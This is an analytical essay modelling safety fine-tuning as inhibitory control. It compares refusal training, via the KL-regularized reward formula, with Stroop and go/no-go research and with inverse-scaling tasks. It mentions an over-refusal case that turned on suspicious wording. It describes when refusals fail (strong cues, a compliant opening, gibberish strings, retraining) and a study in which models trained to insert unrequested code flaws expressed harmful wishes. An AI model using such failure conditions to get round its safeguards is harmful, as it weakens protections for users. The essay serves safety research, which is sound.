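# Safety fine-tuning as inhibitory control over pretrained completions

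## Pretrained continuations, refusals and inhibitory control

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies first train it on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to behave as an assistant. *Safety fine-tuning* is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or a weapon, or to redirect them safely.

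Safety fine-tuning works on most plain requests but fails on some disguised or unusual ones, and these failures can be compared with a kind of human error. A familiar cue can set off a well-practised response, as when someone who has changed jobs drives to the old office by mistake. Psychologists call such a response *prepotent*, and they call the ability to withhold or override it in favour of one that fits the current goal *inhibitory control*. They have studied for decades when that ability fails. If a refusal works by inhibiting an older habit of continuing the text, then refusals should fail under the same conditions. That premise is far from certain, but experiments can test it.

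### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on real documents, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This training produces a *base model*.

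Continuing a text well takes a lot of ability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned long multiplication. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it needs some grasp of what each of them wants.

A base model's *pretrained continuation* is the text it would most probably produce next. *Cue strength* is how strongly the context favours one continuation over others. After "Once upon a", nearly all the probability falls on a single word, while after "My sister went to the" it spreads over hundreds. The base model's log-probabilities measure cue strength in units called *nats*. If two continuations differ by one nat, one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and if they differ by five, it is about 150 times as probable. Adding the log-probabilities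 of successive tokens gives the log-probability of a whole answer, so one can calculate by how many nats a base model favours complying with a request over refusing it.

Given a harmful question, a base model may continue with more questions, as on a web forum, and sometimes it refuses even without safety training. But its training text also contains many questions followed directly by answers, and safety training has to make a refusal more likely than such an answer.

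### Teaching a model to refuse

*Post-training* is all the training that follows the base model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic sequence. Developers first collect conversations with good answers, including refusals, and train the model to predict those answers. The model then produces pairs of answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, is trained to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals become more probable. The paper's own method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the marked pairs, without a separate reward model, but is designed to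 reach the same optimum.

For years, developers trained models to refuse unsafe requests with a single sentence of apology. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the problem with this approach at OpenAI. Refusal training taught models to judge the apparent intent of a request and then answer in full or not at all. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one with more suspicious wording.

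Their replacement, *safe completions*, grades the answer instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and the other for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward even if it is helpful, and a curt refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. On the malicious requests, its safe answers also scored more than a point higher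 on a four-point helpfulness scale. OpenAI used the method in all its GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completion as its main measure on difficult conversations, and extends the idea to the actions a model takes as an agent.

OpenAI also trains its reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, to reason about safety rules, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Developers give a model the written rules for a type of request, record its reasoning and answers, and discard the bad cases. They then train on the remaining cases with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to bring up the rules on its own. This complicates any comparison with inhibition. Once the reasoning includes a statement that the rules forbid a request, the answer continues a different text with a different cue, so refusing is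 closer to following a written reminder than to suppressing a response.

### Why the comparison deserves a test

Much of what psychologists know about inhibiting a response comes from two laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people see colour words printed in coloured ink, such as RED in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word is the more practised response, so people are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink colour don't match.

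In the stop-signal task, people press a key as fast as they can when a symbol appears. On a minority of trials, a tone sounds just after the symbol as a signal not to press. The later the tone, the more often people press despite it. The standard account explains this as a race between going and stopping.

A safe completion is more like the Stroop task, because a different response has to replace the pretrained continuation. The stop-signal task is a closer comparison for a model that breaks off an answer it has started.

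Researchers already describe language models in terms of inhibitory control. In a text version of the Stroop task, *CogBattery* (2026) found that the word interfered with models' answers far more than with people's. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) concluded from a related task that models may have difficulty inhibiting certain responses, and *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) classes the failure to refuse as a "behavioural-control pathology". The mathematics of reward training gives a better reason to take the comparison seriously than this borrowed vocabulary, which proves little.

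Training on reward alone goes wrong, because the best strategy is to put all probability on whichever answer scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

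Here π is the model in training and π_base is the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_base(y|x) over the answers y that π gives to a request x. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

A few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out compactly, give the best possible model. Treat the probability of each answer as a free variable, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative to zero. The result is log π(y|x) = log π_base(y|x) + r(x,y)/β + a constant, where r(x,y) is the reward, or equivalently

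π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Now write this once for refusing and once for complying, and subtract. The constant drops out:

log-odds of refusing = base model's log-odds of refusing + (reward for refusing − reward for complying)/β

This holds exactly for any two answers, and for refusals and compliant answers as whole groups if every answer within a group earns the same reward. The old preference is still a term in the sum, and the reward has to outweigh it separately for each request.

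Take an invented example in which the reward gap divided by β comes to 6 nats in favour of refusing, whatever the request.

| Base model favours complying by | Chance of refusal before training | Log-odds of refusing after training | Chance of refusal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 12% | +4 | 98% |
| 5 nats | 0.7% | +1 | 73% |
| 8 nats | 0.03% | −2 | 12% |

Training multiplied the odds of refusing by about 400 in all three rows. A tester who tried only requests like the one in the first row would call the model safe.

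The penalty has a matching effect during training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) sorts answers into good and bad and calculates that the penalty pulls the log-odds back towards the starting model's value, at a speed proportional to the distance from it. If the reward is removed but the penalty is kept, the model drifts back to where it began.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) also provides a direct link to the psychology. The researchers simulated an agent with two networks. The first produced a default response, and noise in its connections kept it simple. The second could override the first. Training rewarded success and penalised divergence between the two. When the agent learned the Stroop task, the default network's output came to depend only on the word, not on the instruction. The networks diverged most when the agent had to name a colour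 that clashed with the word, and its simulated reaction times followed much the same pattern as people's. When the researchers removed the overriding network in a separate navigation task, the agent headed for its most frequent destination regardless of the goal.

So a penalty of this kind can produce interference, meaning a loss of speed or accuracy from a competing response, even if nobody designed it to. However, the agent's default network keeps running and generates a candidate response on every trial, whereas a post-trained language model is a single network with no base model running underneath it. In the formula, π_base helps describe the result of training, but it doesn't show that two responses compete inside the model.

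### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes perfect training, and real training falls short of it. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the shortfall in four openly available assistants. The assistants gave the preferred of two answers the higher probability 19 to 59 percentage points less often than the formula allows. The researchers also trained models with DPO on pairs of answers that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the run they describe most fully, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly by the point where it should stop.

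Their explanation is that the training error has to fall below log(1 + exp(−βc)) to reverse a preference of c nats. With β at 0.1, the error must fall from 0.69 to 0.37 to reverse a preference of 8 nats, and to 0.007 to reverse one of 50, and long answers can easily differ by that much. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the argument concerns training on fixed pairs. Still, this shortfall leaves more of the old preference in place than the formula does, so it counts in favour of the comparison with inhibitory control.

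If the penalty in the invented example is ten times weaker (a β ten times smaller), the bonus for refusing grows from 6 nats to 60, so a cue of 8 nats hardly matters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that common settings, including weak penalties, tend to define a target with a single peak. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training with a small β drifts towards a handful of acceptable outputs. For refusals, a stock apology would then replace all other responses, at least on requests like those in training.

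The π_base in the formula is also usually a model already fine-tuned on examples, not a raw base model. In the sequence Rafailov and colleagues describe, the penalty keeps the model close to this fine-tuned version, which may have already lost part of the pretrained preference. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that fine-tuning on examples can move a model arbitrarily far from its starting point, whereas reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends towards the nearest solution that works.

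That tendency matters because many developers have now dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert names GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as recipes without one, and notes that reinforcement learning keeps a model fairly close to its starting point anyway. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already observed that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. Lambert's examples come from training for reasoning and tool use, so they do not establish what developers do in safety training. Without the penalty, however, the exact sum no longer follows, and there is only a looser expectation that old preferences persist.

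The example held the reward gap at 6 nats, but the gap also varies with the request. The o3 case shows how much this can matter, since only the wording changed and the information requested stayed the same. When a model complies with a disguised request, the cue may have been too strong or the bonus for refusing may have been close to zero, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. A test of the comparison has to vary cue strength while keeping the harm equally obvious.

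Despite these complications, recent evidence suggests that a model's unsafe answers stay closer to its behavior before safety training than its safe answers do. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) taught six smaller models to reason about safety rules, using reasoning from larger ones. They then compared each model before and after this training, and found that its probabilities and internal activity had changed less on unsafe answers than on safe ones. They also drew eight answers to each request and kept the one whose internal activity was least like the earlier model's. This cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given kind of attack, by an average of 28 to 35% on three collections of attacks.

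The result fits the inhibitory-control account, with two reservations. The earlier models were not base models, since they had already had some post-training. Also, later training moved the models towards careful reasoning and refusal, so an answer with neither would resemble the earlier model's whether or not the earlier behaviour was being inhibited.

### What the comparison predicts

Together, the human findings and the formula give seven predictions.

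1. Refusals should fail more often the more strongly the context cues the pretrained continuation.
2. They should fail more often once a compliant answer has already begun.
3. They should fail more often when nothing in the request makes the harm easy to notice.
4. They should fail more often under load, when the model has other demanding material to handle at the same time.
5. They should fail more often when refusals have been rare, as people who seldom have to stop become worse at stopping.
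6. They should fail more often after long effort, if anything in a model corresponds to fatigue.
7. A suppressed response should return after much less retraining than it would take to learn from nothing.

The formula alone supports the predictions about cue strength, started answers, unnoticed harm and the easy return of pretrained behavior. A started answer becomes part of the context. If a compliant first sentence raises the base model's preference for complying from 2 to 8 nats, the chance of a refusal in the invented example drops from 98% to 12%. The reward gap is smaller when the model doesn't notice the harm, and retraining only has to cancel the bonus to bring the pretrained behavior back. The formula has no terms for load, rarity or fatigue, so the predictions about them rest only on the analogy with people, which makes them a harder test of that analogy.

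### The rival view

The main alternative is that a model refuses because the character it is playing would refuse, without suppressing anything. A novelist can similarly write an honest clerk without fighting an urge to make the clerk steal. Marks and colleagues call their version of this view the persona selection model. In their account, a base model learns to write many characters because its training text is full of them, and post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant.

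Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite concerns how narrow training affects behavior in other contexts. Models trained to insert unrequested security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Character selection explains both results, since inserting flaws suggests a malicious character when nobody asked for them and an obedient one when someone did. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found an internal pattern marking Assistant-like characters in base models. They are unsure how complete their account is, and they warn that patterns surviving from pretraining may be the easiest ones for researchers to find.

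The formula fits both views, so it can't be used to decide between them. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. Selection is an update of this kind, applied to a belief about who is speaking. The two views also share some predictions. Marks and colleagues, too, expect a compliant opening to lead to a compliant answer, since a character who has started to help will probably carry on.

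The two views explain refusal failures differently when a familiar phrase or a heavy load causes them and nothing in the context suggests a different speaker. The inhibition view predicts such failures. The selection view must attribute them to the model playing its character badly, which is how Marks and colleagues already explain odd arithmetic slips and the strings of near-gibberish that can switch refusals off. That explanation may be right, but it could account for almost any failure. Retraining distinguishes the views more clearly, because removing inhibition should release the particular responses it suppressed, while selecting a new character should change the model's behavior everywhere.

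## Stroop interference in people and in language models

The prediction that refusals fail more often under stronger cues comes from the Stroop task, the best-studied case of a habit interfering with an instruction.

### What Stroop found

In 1886 the psychologist James McKeen Cattell reported that people take longer to name a colour aloud than to read the word for it. He thought that reading had become automatic through practice, while naming a colour still took deliberate effort. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, put the two into conflict by printing the words red, blue, green, brown and purple in inks that never matched them, 100 words to a sheet.

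Seventy students read the words aloud and ignored the ink colour. They took 43.3 seconds per sheet, compared with 41.0 seconds for the same words in black, a difference Stroop did not consider reliable. In another experiment, 100 students named the ink colours and ignored the words. They took 110.3 seconds, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares. Conflicting words therefore slowed colour naming by 74%, much more than conflicting colours slowed reading.

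Both groups were given the same mismatched words, so a mismatch alone does not slow people down. The slowdown also depends on which response they have practised more. Stroop pointed out that people learn one response to a printed word, reading it, but many to a colour. They may admire the colour, reach for it or avoid it, and only sometimes name it.

Stroop's third experiment tested how practice affects interference. For eight days, 32 students named the ink colours of 200 mismatched words a day. Their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds, but the interference did not disappear. The practice also made the ink colours interfere with reading. The students' time to read mismatched words rose from 19.4 seconds before the training to 34.8 seconds after it, then fell to 22.0 seconds a day later, when they had read just 200 more. Stroop concluded that it is easier to revive an old association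 than to strengthen a new one against it. If safety fine-tuning resembles this practice, the pretrained behaviour should return just as easily.

### How practice changes interference

*Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) reviewed some 400 studies that came after Stroop's and repeated his first two experiments, with almost the same results. Fifty people took 41.2 seconds to read colour words printed in black and 41.6 seconds to read them in conflicting colours. Forty people took 59.8 seconds to name the colours of squares and 102.3 seconds to name the ink colours of conflicting words.

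MacLeod also listed 18 findings that any theory has to explain. Several show that the amount of interference depends on the word. A word that has nothing to do with colour barely slows people down, and the more closely a word is associated with colour, the more it interferes. A colour word interferes more if it is also one of the permitted answers. Matching words, such as RED in red ink, speed people up, but by much less than conflicting words slow them down.

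The effect of reading practice is less simple than Stroop's explanation suggests. Interference appears as children learn to read and is greatest around the second or third year of school. It then declines until about the age of 60, even though people keep reading. But age is a poor measure of practice, because much else develops along with reading, including the ability to stick to an instruction.

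MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar separated the effects of practice and age in an experiment published in 1988. They taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes "green", "pink", "orange" and "blue", then showed them the shapes in conflicting colours. After one day of training, the colour interfered with naming the shape, but not vice versa. After five days, each interfered with the other. After 20 days, only the shape interfered. Colour naming had become the weaker habit, although people could still do it as well as before.

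This result also counts against the idea that the faster response arrives first and blocks the slower one. Even after 20 days, people did not name shapes faster than colours. Other researchers showed the colour 400 milliseconds before the word, and it still did not interfere with reading.

### A network that learns to interfere

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a small neural network that reproduces most of these results. It has one pathway for ink colours and another for words. Both lead to the same two output units, one for saying "red" and one for saying "green". In each pathway, input units pass activity to intermediate units, which pass it on to the outputs. Each connection has a numerical strength, which training adjusts to reduce the network's errors.

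During training, the network received words about ten times as often as colours, and never both together. The connections in the word pathway therefore became stronger, which is the only difference between reading and colour naming in the model.

Instructions change how strongly the network's units respond to a stimulus. The activity of a unit is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is its total input. This curve is steep around x = 0 and almost flat when x is very negative, so a unit with a very negative input barely responds to a stimulus. Cohen and colleagues gave every intermediate unit a constant input of about −4. An instruction to name the colour switches on an attention unit, which adds 4 to the units in the colour pathway and makes them fully responsive, while the units in the word pathway stay less responsive.

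Now suppose the instruction is to name the colour and the stimulus is a conflicting word.

1. The colour contributes 2.20 to its intermediate unit. With attention, the total is 2.20 − 4 + 4 = 2.20, which gives an activity of 0.90.
2. The word contributes 2.63 to its own unit. Without attention, the total is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, which gives an activity of 0.20. If no word were present, the activity would be 0.02.
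3. Both units send their activity on to the outputs. The colour wins, but the word adds support to the wrong answer, and it does so through stronger connections.
4. Evidence for each answer builds up over many small steps until one answer reaches a threshold. The conflict slows this down, so the response comes later.

When the instruction is to read the word, the unattended colour unit reaches an activity of only 0.14 and its connections are weaker, so it has almost no effect on reading. In the network, as in people, matching words help only a little, because the correct output is already close to its maximum and extra support can raise it less than opposition can lower it.

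Attention in this network only adds support to the weaker pathway, and nothing suppresses the word. Cohen and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and suspected that real attention does some supporting and some suppressing. Psychologists still dispute whether inhibition exists as a separate process. But the model shows that the standard example of inhibitory control needs only two habits of unequal strength and some support for the weaker one. The formula for reward training has a similar structure, with the reward as the added support.

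In this model, interference arises within a single network because training made some connections stronger than others. Interference therefore does not require a separate network for the default response, such as the one in the agent that Moskovitz and colleagues simulated.

### When "doctor" means "forest"

If the account applies to language models, an instruction that conflicts with a well-trained association should be harder to follow than one that doesn't, and the difficulty should grow with the strength of the association. Earlier test sets such as Redefine and Memo Trap used instructions that conflicted with familiar symbols and phrases. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) added a control like Stroop's coloured squares and a separate measurement of the association.

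Each of Wang's 176 items gives a familiar word a temporary meaning. In one, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to supply a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. Wang compared the log-probabilities of "forest", which follows from the definition, and "hospital", which follows from the usual meaning. The neutral version replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question with a word that has few associations, such as "class", and keeps the same two continuations.

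Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which has about 2 billion parameters, gave "forest" a log-probability 8.03 nats higher than "hospital" when the defined word was "doctor". Over six neutral words, the gap averaged 16.64 nats. The difference, 8.61 nats, is the interference. "Forest" was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" after a neutral word and about 3,000 times as probable after "doctor". Because "forest" was more probable in both cases, a test that recorded only the more probable word would have missed the interference.

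This item is an extreme case. Wang tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using four phrasings of each item. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 nats and was above zero in every model.

To measure the strength of the habit, Wang also asked each model for a word related to "doctor" without a glossary and recorded how strongly it preferred "hospital" to "forest". Each additional nat of this preference was associated with 0.086 nats more interference, or 0.114 nats after Wang controlled for word frequency, phrasing, model family, size and several other differences.

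A stronger habit interferes more, but the effect is small. The margin falls by only about 0.1 nats for each extra nat of preference for "hospital". If the definition added a fixed bonus to "forest" and left the old preference untouched, the margin would fall by close to 1 nat. Random error in measuring the preference would also flatten the slope, but to reduce it from 1 to 0.1, error would have to make up nine-tenths of the variation in the measured preference. More probably, the definition removes most of the old preference instead of outweighing it.

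The results differ by kind of redefinition. The last two columns of the table are averages over the five models that Wang tested both as base models and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Items | Extra interference per nat of preference | Interference in base models (nats) | Interference after instruction tuning (nats) |
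|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 80 | 0.026 (not reliably above zero) | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | 36 | 0.202 | 3.53 | 4.58 |
| Second meaning | "jaguar" means "car" | 30 | 0.150 | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means "process" | 30 | 0.185 | 2.47 | 2.72 |

The strength of the habit made no measurable difference for opposites. This may be partly because Wang had to ask for "a synonym" in these items and for "a related word" in the others.

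Over all items, instruction tuning reduced interference from 2.34 to 2.09 nats in these five pairs, and by 0.74 nats in Wang's analysis with controls. The table shows that the whole reduction in the pairs came from opposites. Interference rose after tuning for the other three kinds of item, so learning to follow instructions did not give these models a general ability to override a habitual response.

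Larger models also showed less interference in Wang's analysis. Wang tested two families, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, at two sizes each. In the base models, interference rose with size, from 2.31 to 2.71 nats in Qwen2.5 and from 1.67 to 2.33 in Gemma 2. In the tuned models it fell, from 2.58 to 1.72 in Qwen2.5 and from 2.56 to 1.31 in Gemma 2. Two families are too few to settle the question, but size seems to reduce interference only in combination with tuning, perhaps because a larger model learns both stronger associations and a better grasp of instructions.

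### Restoring the new meaning

Wang also tested which internal activity restores the lost margin, using activation patching, a method that copies activity from one run of a model into another. Wang copied activity from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the word's later appearance in the question. The experiment covered only opposites, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

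Copying the activity at all three places restored 92 to 106% of the lost margin, depending on the model. Copying it at the best two, the defined word and its later appearance, restored 59 to 89%. When Wang repeated the three-place version but took the activity for the new meaning from a different item, the result was worse in all 142 cases, and the average margin was smaller than with no copying.

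The separate scores of the two candidate words show why. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the successful procedure lowered the familiar word's score by 3.7 nats and left the correct word's almost unchanged. When the activity came from the wrong item, the familiar word's score fell further, by 6.0 nats, but the correct word's fell by 8.0, so weakening the familiar response did not help.

The same holds in Cohen and colleagues' network, where control works by supporting the right answer. For refusals, it would mean that an intervention can make compliance less probable without making a sensible refusal more probable, so researchers have to measure both. The evidence is limited, however, for two reasons. The activity from a different item usually carried a different new meaning as well, so Wang may have inserted a wrong answer rather than only removed support for the right one. Opposites were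 also the only items for which the strength of the habit had no clear effect.

### Naming colours in text and in pictures

Wang measured interference that rarely changes an answer. *CogBattery* tested 54 open models from 23 families on text versions of the Stroop task and other psychological tests. In its Stroop task, a written label replaced the ink colour, and the model had to give the label and ignore the colour word. Here the conflict did cause models to answer incorrectly.

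| | Accuracy when word and colour match | Accuracy when they conflict | Answers that repeat the word when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 language models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

When the models got conflicting items wrong, they mostly repeated the word, as expected from interference. But people and models took different tests. The human figures come from an earlier study in which people saw real colours and answered under time pressure, and nobody gave people the text version that the models took.

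Interference slowed Stroop's students down, but they made few errors. A language model that answers directly can't slow down when two answers compete, because it does about the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. The conflict can only appear as an error or as a lower probability for the correct answer.

A more serious problem with calling these errors a Stroop effect is that it isn't obvious why a model should have a stronger habit of repeating the word than the label, or the reverse. Both are written colour names in the text version, whereas people doing the original task have practised reading far more than naming colours. *CogBattery* asked only for the label, so its data can't show whether the label would interfere just as much with reporting the word. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the errors come from mixing up two similar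 pieces of text.

The effect was also much smaller in larger models. In the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by 4.3 percentage points more than in people (95% interval −3.1 to 14.2). Only three of the nine had a larger increase than people.

Images match Stroop's design more closely than text does, because the ink can be a real colour. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Teker, Xiao and colleagues made 100 images of colour words, 90 of them in conflicting ink. They first tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. On the conflicting images, CLIP picked the right caption for the written word 97.8% of the time and for the ink colour only about 20% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a colour, CLIP identified the ink in about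 78% of cases. CLIP could therefore detect the colour, but a readable word interfered, an asymmetry that the text version could not establish.

Teker and colleagues also tested models that write out their answers. One of them, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, named the ink colour correctly in 60.0% of the conflicting images when given a short question asking only for the colour. Accuracy fell to 31.1% with a longer prompt that included an instruction to ignore the written word. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it. However, the two prompts also differed in other ways, and accuracy ranged from 24 to 97% across nine other wordings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of instructions to ignore something, and the wide range shows that a result from a single prompt can be very misleading.

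### Withholding a response

Psychologists also study inhibitory control with the go/no-go task. People press a key when they see one signal and do nothing when they see another. Usually most of the signals require a press, so pressing soon becomes a habit. A press at the wrong signal counts as a false alarm. In the stop-signal task, by contrast, the instruction to hold back arrives after the response has started.

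In the text version, the models had to answer PRESS to one colour word and WITHHOLD to others. People made false alarms on 21.4% of the no-go trials and the 54 models on 25.4%, but the difference was not reliable. The nine largest models made no false alarms.

Across all 54 models, the Stroop task was far harder for models than for people, while go/no-go was about equally hard. If one faculty of inhibition governed both tasks, the models should have been worse than people at go/no-go too. But the two tasks may not require the same thing of a model. People develop an urge to press because they respond quickly and repeatedly. A model has no key to press and no deadline, and nothing in its pretraining favors PRESS over WITHHOLD. For the largest models, go/no-go may amount to looking up a simple rule, so their perfect score is weak evidence of how they would perform when a strong habit is present.

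*CogBattery* tested more directly whether such tasks belong together. It sorted 13 tasks into five traditional groups, including a cognitive control group that contained the Stroop, go/no-go and flanker tasks. It then tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on the remaining one, beyond what its general level of performance already predicted. Using the groups reduced the prediction error by 3%, an improvement too small to be reliable, and about 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. Because the test covered all five groups at once, models may still have a shared ability to inhibit responses. But the result gives no reason to treat a score on one inhibition task as a measure of inhibition in general, let alone of how reliably a model refuses.

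The flanker task also produced a mixed result. In this task, people see a row of letters and respond to the middle one, while the letters around it may call for a different response. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave 32 such rows to six open models in 30 prompt formats. The models were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same response. When the surrounding letters called for a different response from the middle one, accuracy was about 40 to 60%, compared with 93 to 96% in people.

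Guessing between the two possible answers would produce about the same result. A model that always followed the surrounding letters would have scored close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have had trouble working out which letter was in the middle, which would explain the result without any failure of inhibition. In *CogBattery*'s flanker task, which used arrows, conflict reduced accuracy more in the models than in people, but the difference was reliable only among the 18 models that did better than chance on the easy rows.

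### From word meanings to refusals

Wang's results bear most directly on the prediction about cue strength. They confirm its direction for three of the four kinds of redefinition, but the slope is small. In the invented example of reward training, where the slope is 1, increasing the preference for complying from 2 to 8 nats lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 12%. If safety fine-tuning acted on pretrained preferences as Wang's definitions do, with a slope of 0.086, the same increase would lower it only to 97%. Even the steepest slope in Wang's data, 0.202, would lower it only to 94%. Cue strength would then explain few failures unless the model was already about as likely to comply as to refuse.

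There are reasons to expect a steeper slope for refusals. Wang's definitions are in the prompt and name the exact word whose usual meaning no longer applies. A refusal learned in training often has no such statement to rely on, and the model must first recognise that the request is harmful. A reasoning model that writes out the relevant safety rule before answering is closer to Wang's setup. If this difference matters, the reasoning model's refusals should depend less on cue strength than those of a model that answers immediately.

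None of the experiments tested this, because none involved refusals. "Hospital" is not a harmful answer, and no developer had trained the models to avoid it. Wang's models also had at most 9 billion parameters, and *CogBattery* covered only open models, so neither included the most capable systems of 2026. The *CogBattery* results suggest that those systems would make few plain Stroop errors, but interference could still affect their probabilities without causing errors, as it did in the "doctor" item. To find out whether similar interference affects refusals, researchers would have to vary cue strength and record the probability of a refusal as well as whether one occurs.

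## Famous phrases, redefined symbols and altered riddles

Many weaknesses of language models have disappeared as developers trained larger models on more text, but interference from habits could be an exception. A larger model learns the common continuations of its training text more thoroughly, so its habits should be stronger. Unless its ability to override them grows as fast, it will follow an unusual instruction less well than a smaller model does. Researchers call this decline in performance with increasing model size *inverse scaling*.

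### Tasks that larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for such tasks. The organisers tested its 99 submissions on several series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Most were base models, and training them had taken between 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. Eleven tasks won a third prize, but none won a second or grand prize, partly because the contestants had not shown convincingly that failure would matter in the real world.

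In four of the winning tasks, an instruction conflicts with a familiar continuation. The organisers compared the model's probabilities for two possible answers and counted the more probable one as its choice, so guessing would score 50%. People who checked a sample of each task agreed with the intended answer every time.

*Resisting Correction* asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included. In one example the sentence contains the misspelling "prios", and the model has to prefer "prios" to "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, and larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy partly recovered at the largest sizes in some series, but DeepMind's Chinchilla series was the only one in which the largest model did better than the smallest.

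The decline was steeper in two series of post-trained models, which is odd because post-training is supposed to make models better at following instructions. Perhaps it also trained them to fix typos, as a helpful assistant would. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the results for one of these series, from Anthropic, may have been affected by the prompt format, because its models were designed for dialogue and the organisers did not reformat the prompts.

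*Memo Trap* asks for a variation on a well-known phrase. The model is given "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow" and has to choose "heavy" over "fonder". Most model series got steadily worse with size. GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version of it both scored below chance, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. One part of the task is close to a safety problem, since a model asked for a positive statement can instead recite a harmful text from memory, such as a racist law. The organisers caution that a model might choose the familiar word and still continue to a new ending. For example, "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy" would satisfy the instruction.

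*Redefine* gives a symbol a new meaning. After "Redefine π as 462", the first digit of π is 4, not 3. Every model series started above chance, and in each the largest model did worse than the smallest. More than half ended at or below chance. The trends were noisy, so the decline from one size to the next is less certain than the overall direction.

In *Pattern Match Suppression*, the model must continue a sequence that alternates between two symbols so that it ends unexpectedly. After "A, B, A, B, A," the right answer is another A. Almost every model failed. The smallest ones got a few right, possibly because they had not picked up the pattern, and the only larger models to score above zero were the two versions of GPT-4 and some fine-tuned GPT-3 models. McKenzie and colleagues concede that "unexpectedly" is vague, though people had no trouble with it. The model's habit here is a general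 tendency to continue whatever pattern the prompt contains, whereas in Memo Trap it has memorised a particular sequence.

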